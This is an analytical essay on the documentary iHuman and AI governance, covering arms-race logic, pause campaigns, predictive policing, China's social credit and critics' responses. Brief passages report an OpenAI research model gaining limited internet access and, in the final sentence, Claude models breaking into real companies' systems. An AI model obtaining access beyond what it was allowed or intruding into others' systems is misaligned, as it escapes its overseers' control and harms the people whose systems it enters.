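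Two data centres can't represent two countries, but a broader comparison supports the same conclusion. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. It attributes much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up to American export controls. A gap in computing power doesn't produce an equal gap in ability, because developers can learn from methods their rivals have published. In 2018, Work made this point when he predicted "a world of fast leaders and fast followers".

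In clips played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the US "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Both can be right, because a country that is ahead can still lose. But a large lead is a reason to spend more time on safety, and talk of an arms race makes that time harder to justify.

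In 2018 Work told reporters that he would never start from the belief that America was ahead, and that the country should act as though the two sides were "even-Steven". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, believing the sides are even is the most dangerous belief a leader could hold, though it may help motivate a defence ministry. When everyone knows every team's skill, the leading team sets its safety at the size of its lead divided by *e*, so a leader that thinks it has no lead takes no precautions. Work did add that his task force would not treat the competition as an arms race.

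### Is it impossible to stop?

Schmidhuber finds regulation of AI attractive as an idea but impossible in practice. Scientists are too curious to care about it, he says, and armies will ignore it because they can't risk falling behind. The Americans will say that if they don't build a weapon, the Chinese will, and the Chinese will say the same about the Russians.

Speakers at the end of the film disagree with Schmidhuber. One calls AI inevitable but still wants rules to prevent its use as a weapon. Another calls for international governance, and a third insists that the new technology "can't be a law-free zone". They are right to separate the question of whether AI is inevitable from whether it can be regulated, which Schmidhuber treats as one question. Cars may have been inevitable too, but governments could still impose speed limits and driving tests.

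Ny Tid objected that the experts in *iHuman* keep repeating the "dangerous half-truth" that nobody can stop this development, and that Schei should have challenged it more. The reviewer thought the dark future they describe was becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that their warnings sounded rather like advertising. Schmidhuber's own example shows how the prophecy could fulfil itself. If each army builds a weapon only because it believes the others will, that belief causes the race.

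How far this goes depends on what each side would do if it trusted the other. If both would rather hold back as long as the other did, then spreading the idea that restraint is hopeless is harmful, and reassurance could end the race. If either would still build to get ahead, trust is not enough. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model are in the second situation when µ is less than *en*, because a team gains by cutting safety even if all the others are completely safe. They would need a verifiable agreement.

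Checking is more practical than Schmidhuber suggests, because training a leading model requires facilities large enough to show up in satellite images. Cottier and Bye used such images to measure Horinger, and found that whole villages had made way for data centres. The images don't show what a data centre is computing, though, and better algorithms could make smaller sites sufficient. Earlier treaties also have a mixed record. Most countries renounced biological weapons under the 1972 convention, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a huge programme.

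### Pauses, promises and talks

Tegmark has spent much of the time since the film trying to prove the fatalists wrong. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023, his Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but the leading companies carried on, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

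The letter's failure is evidence against appeals to companies' goodwill, but not against regulation, since no government imposed the moratorium. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Unlike a six-month pause, this ban would not expire before the safety problem was solved. Someone would have to decide when a consensus exists and which AI research counts as work on superintelligence.

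OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. A leading developer can therefore stop during a race when it sees a danger in its own systems. However, the pause lasted only eleven days, and the company alone decided when the danger had passed.

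Since 2023 Anthropic's policy had been to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. There is a serious argument for doing so, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But every company can tell itself that it is the careful one. Tegmark signed a November 2026 statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

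Commitments that cover all the main rivals avoid this problem. Six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of them loses ground to the other five by complying. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company can ignore an auditor's findings and continue at the same pace.

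Military rivalry is the harder part of Schmidhuber's argument, and the evidence on it is only a few months old. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

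Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Neither government has proposed slowing AGI development, let alone building AGI together as Sutskever wanted. But they would have little reason to set up a channel for incidents if each were certain that the other would ignore every rule.

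## How the film sets future danger beside present harm

Most of *iHuman* is about AI that companies, police forces and armies were already using in 2019. In the transcript that Piroddi introduces, about 2,000 of the roughly 8,900 words, or 22%, concern AGI. That count covers everything the speakers say about machines that match or outdo people at most tasks and about how to build them, such as Schmidhuber's remarks on his curious robot. Including their thoughts on factory robots, regulation and what makes people human would raise the share to about 30%.

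Schei splits the AGI material into four main passages and puts reporting on existing AI before each of them.

| Reporting on existing AI | AGI passage that follows | Approximate words on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms in social media, insurance and hiring | Schmidhuber and Sutskever on what they are building | 850 |
| Cambridge Analytica, Google and Facebook's advertising, political polarisation | The thousand fast-thinking friends, giant data centres | 400 |
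| Job losses, facial recognition, Palantir, predictive policing, Project Maven, autonomous weapons | Brains in silicon, self-improvement, superintelligence | 300 |
| Chinese technology companies, social credit, Xinjiang, the Dragonfly search engine, deepfakes | The goals of the first AGIs, the highway comparison, Schmidhuber's stepping stone | 450 |

The order of scenes has the most effect when the film discusses job losses. A speaker says that AGI is "going to make us obsolete", and Schei then cuts to old product launches by Apple and Microsoft and a warning that driverless cars will eliminate 10 million jobs in the United States. Viewers could easily think these are all part of one process, although driverless cars don't need general intelligence. Elsewhere, Schei keeps AGI and present harms apart for much longer. The film moves from facial recognition through Palantir, policing and Maven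 to autonomous weapons in about 2,000 words without mentioning AGI.

The animation connects present harm and future danger again through a single shape-shifting figure. Theodor Groeneboom designed the figure, which WordDisk's *iHuman (film)* describes as a character that develops through the film. Kempler compared it to a monster by H. R. Giger, the Swiss artist who designed the creature in *Alien*. Using one growing figure throughout makes Facebook's ranking software and a future AGI look like the same creature at different ages, but software that ranks posts does not mature into AGI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that humanlike images may make speculative machines feel more real, but notes that researchers have yet to establish how large this effect is.

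### What the two subjects have in common

Schei connects future danger to present harm mainly through the ownership of AI. In its synopsis, the British Council says the film investigates "the power concentration of the multi-billion-dollar AI-industry". The film's most detailed example is Project Maven, for which the Pentagon wanted Google's help because human teams could get through only 15% of its drone footage. Eric Schmidt chaired both Google's parent company and a board that urged the Pentagon to use more AI. Google told its staff that the work was worth at most $9 million, but a reporter in the film says that, according to internal emails, it was worth up to $250 million and could lead to contracts worth $10 billion.

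Google is linked to both present harm and future danger through ownership, since it also owned the AGI developer DeepMind. Ownership is a weaker link for the film's main AGI builders, because OpenAI had no advertising or surveillance business in 2019 and Schmidhuber ran a Swiss research institute.

Shared techniques also link the present harms to the future danger. The neural networks behind facial recognition and deepfakes learn from data, as Sutskever expects AGI to do, and their engineers often can't explain a particular result. One speaker applies this to decisions about bail, saying "we have no clue really how they work". That is misleading for some bail software. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use, adds up points for nine factors such as age and past convictions, and anyone can read the formula. A defendant may still have good reason to call the assessment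 unfair.

Sutskever links future danger and present harm more closely when he says that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". The remark comes about 15% of the way through the transcript, in a list with fake news, cyberattacks and automated weapons. He doesn't explain how AI would make a dictatorship stable, but dictators have always depended on people who might desert them, such as soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd or officials who could leak plans. Automated weapons and surveillance would keep working even if those people deserted.

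About 70% of the way through, the film turns to the Chinese region of Xinjiang, its closest example of a lasting dictatorship supported by AI. Speakers describe facial recognition cameras, checkpoints and QR codes outside the homes of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. A predictive policing program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform lists people for political re-education. Xinjiang is evidence that AI can make a dictatorship harsher, but not that one will last forever, because people still had to staff the checkpoints and guard the camps.

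A later survey of experts supports Sutskever's list, though its results were far from a consensus. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

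### Misuse and loss of control

People misusing AI could cause all of those problems, as well as Tegmark's "brutal global dictatorship". The highway comparison is about losing control of AI. A perfectly obedient AI would remove that danger, but it would also be ideal for a dictator.

Laws, courts and employees can restrain people who misuse AI. After staff protested and some resigned, Google chose not to renew its Maven contract. In July 2019 it told the US Senate that it had ended Dragonfly, its planned censored search engine for China. Nobody in the film mentions either outcome, which makes protest seem weaker than it was. However, in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

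Protest would achieve nothing against a system that its owners could no longer control. Preventing that loss of control takes alignment research, testing and a reliable way to shut the system down. A measure against one danger can also make the other worse. If a developer lets anyone download a powerful model, no single company can monopolise it, but nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

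The film tends to blur the distinction between AI that people control and AI that acts for itself. Near the end, a speaker says that AI will simply amplify the goals of "whoever controls it", which contradicts Sutskever's talk, minutes earlier, of AGIs "operating on their own behalf". When the speakers discuss autonomous weapons, they worry about a president who ignores international law and about a swarm of drones attacking a city in ways nobody can predict. A review on Filmuforia instead said that these weapons are frightening because they could turn against the people who program them.

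### How predictive policing feeds itself

Predictive policing is the film's clearest case of a harm that doesn't depend on AGI. A speaker explains that American police stop Black and Hispanic people more often than white people, so police records exaggerate crime in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. Software uses these records to decide where to send officers. The officers then make more arrests there, and those arrests are added to the data for the next forecast.

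Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of drug dealing, but police have recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second because they patrolled the first more. The software sends 80% of patrols to the neighbourhood with more recorded offences. If officers record 100 offences a month, in proportion to where they patrol, the totals after a year will be 1,020 and 280. The first neighbourhood's share of recorded offences will have risen from 60% to 78%, although drug dealing is still equal.

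The effect would be weaker for burglary, which victims report wherever the police are. For drug offences, the effect undermines another speaker's concession that prediction will "make for more effective policing", since the software sends officers to the wrong places. A city can break the loop by leaving drug arrests out of the data, sending some patrols at random or dropping the software.

The police can switch their software off, but it still shares a problem with the AGI that people fear. The city wants to find crime, but the software predicts what the police will record. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) begins its account of AI escaping control with this same difficulty of specifying what people really want.

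### China's social credit system

The film is less reliable on social credit. One speaker says the Chinese government combines people's financial records, criminal records and online comments to rate their trustworthiness. The speaker adds that people with poor ratings can't challenge them, and may find out only when they try to buy a plane ticket or enrol a child in school. Piroddi's essay also describes facial recognition as part of the system.

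Researchers had corrected much of this before the premiere. A year earlier, Horsley wrote in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* that China had no single, all-pervasive ranking. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) reported that the evaluated data did not include facial recognition or AI. According to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, social credit is a loose collection of schemes, mostly without scores, that mainly enforce economic regulations. Some local governments did use volunteers to score residents.

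The speaker's description fits a few cities much better. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarises a study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas of a city of one million people, which they call Meritown. Every adult there starts with 1,000 points and can gain or lose points under 389 rules. Police monitor people with the lowest grade. A quarter of the 71 most severe offences are political, and two-thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the local government, which is legal. Residents can appeal online, though, and only 19 of China's roughly 330 cities have such systems.

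The travel bans are real, but they come from blacklists. The Supreme People's Court lists about nine million people for disobeying court orders, and it has listed companies for unpaid fines of just 500 yuan (about $70). In 2019 China's economic planning agency told local governments to use points only as rewards, and most of the scoring experiments later closed or fell out of use.

China's recent social credit policy has focused on businesses. *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* (Interesse, 2025) describes March 2025 guidelines that restrict "seriously dishonest" companies, and the law firm CMS describes an April 2026 plan for rating companies' credit. China had not enacted a national social credit law by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

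Schei moves directly from social credit to Xinjiang, which makes them look like stages of the same project. But the film's only evidence of software selecting people for detention comes from Xinjiang.

### Sutskever's interviews in 2023

The Guardian's short film of November 2023 reuses Sutskever's interviews from *iHuman* but omits most of the material around them, including Cambridge Analytica, Palantir, predictive policing and Xinjiang. The editors kept his warnings about fake news, cyberattacks, weapons and dictatorships, and added clips about ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause.

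*iHuman* soon moves from his list to the data people leave online and how Facebook could use it to sway voters. In the short film, news of the pause letter immediately follows the word "dictatorships". The same sentence that warns about powerful people in the 2019 documentary sounds more like a warning about AI itself in the 2023 short.

His forecasts also seem better supported in the short film, because many viewers in 2023 had used ChatGPT. Viewers in 2019 had to take the forecast of "dramatically more intelligent systems" largely on trust. News in Levels' *AI scientist documentary* (2023), a lesson for English learners, even says he was developing "the chat language model" during the interviews, but those ended three years before ChatGPT came out.

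In the short film, Sutskever says that AGI might come soon or take much longer, and that the chance of its coming soon is high enough to take seriously. This careful statement, which *iHuman* lacks, is much easier to defend than *iHuman*'s claim that AGI is "going to be built", because it would be reasonable even if AGI took another fifty years.

### What critics thought

Critics mostly admired the film's ambition but disagreed about its gloom. Amber Wilkinson of Screen Daily called it "a solid introduction to the topic" but thought it always explored the worst case, with "portentous" sound and music. Camden Ferrell of disappointment media found it mixed at times but still timely and informative. Cinema Bang found it one-sided and said the interviewees seemed to have been picked for their suspicion of AI. That complaint is fair for the passages on Google and Facebook, which both refused to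 comment, but it doesn't apply to Schmidhuber, who is delighted by what he is building.

Wilkinson's example of speculation was Kosinski's claim about recognising sexuality from faces, not anything about AGI. His study used photographs from a dating site, where grooming and camera angle could have helped the software as much as face shape. Her review also connects the phrase "infinitely stable dictatorships" with facial recognition and the Uyghurs. Sutskever says it long before the film discusses either subject, so the connection must come from Schei's editing or Wilkinson's summary.

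### Does talk of extinction distract people?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. If the editors were right, Schei's AGI passages could weaken her reporting on policing and surveillance.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read none. They all then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

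The items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe. The best evidence that the items distracted people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, in which the expected impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 people.

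These results are strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much less informative about legislators or research funders, who have limited time and money. No group read about both kinds of danger together, whereas viewers of *iHuman* see both in one film.

Swoboda and colleagues examined the political side of the argument, whose supporters say that talk of extinction fuels investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate and turns politicians' attention towards future AI. They found little evidence that such talk causes any of this, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. They note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. However, we can't tell from a few laws what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.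 One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.

Putting present harms first may also persuade more viewers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested their messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, the AGI passages are the less persuasive part of *iHuman* for most viewers, even if the danger they describe is greater.

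### Two documentaries from 2026

Two films at the 2026 Sundance festival each focus on one side of Schei's subject. In *The AI Doc*, Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell ask whether AGI will bring disaster or abundance, and interview the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One speaker compares people to ants in the path of a freeway, much as Sutskever compares them to animals. In *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, Tallerico (2026) wanted more on AI that makes fake nude images or teaches people how to kill themselves, and on whether the rich would keep the benefits.

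According to Adams (2026), in *"Ghost in the Machine" Is a Documentary*, Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* traces machine learning back to statisticians who supported eugenics and treats promises of AGI as a sales pitch to investors. Dan McQuillan, who appears in the film, says the link to eugenics is "not metaphorical", because a technical elite is again using scientific language to decide who counts (Goldsmiths, *AI's deep political project revealed in new documentary*).

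That history is a good reason to distrust software that sorts people by their faces, including Kosinski's. But it has little bearing on whether AGI is possible, because a method's origins don't determine what it can do. Companies have a financial motive to exaggerate AGI, but what they build can still be dangerous. In 2026, for example, Claude models broke into real companies' systems.
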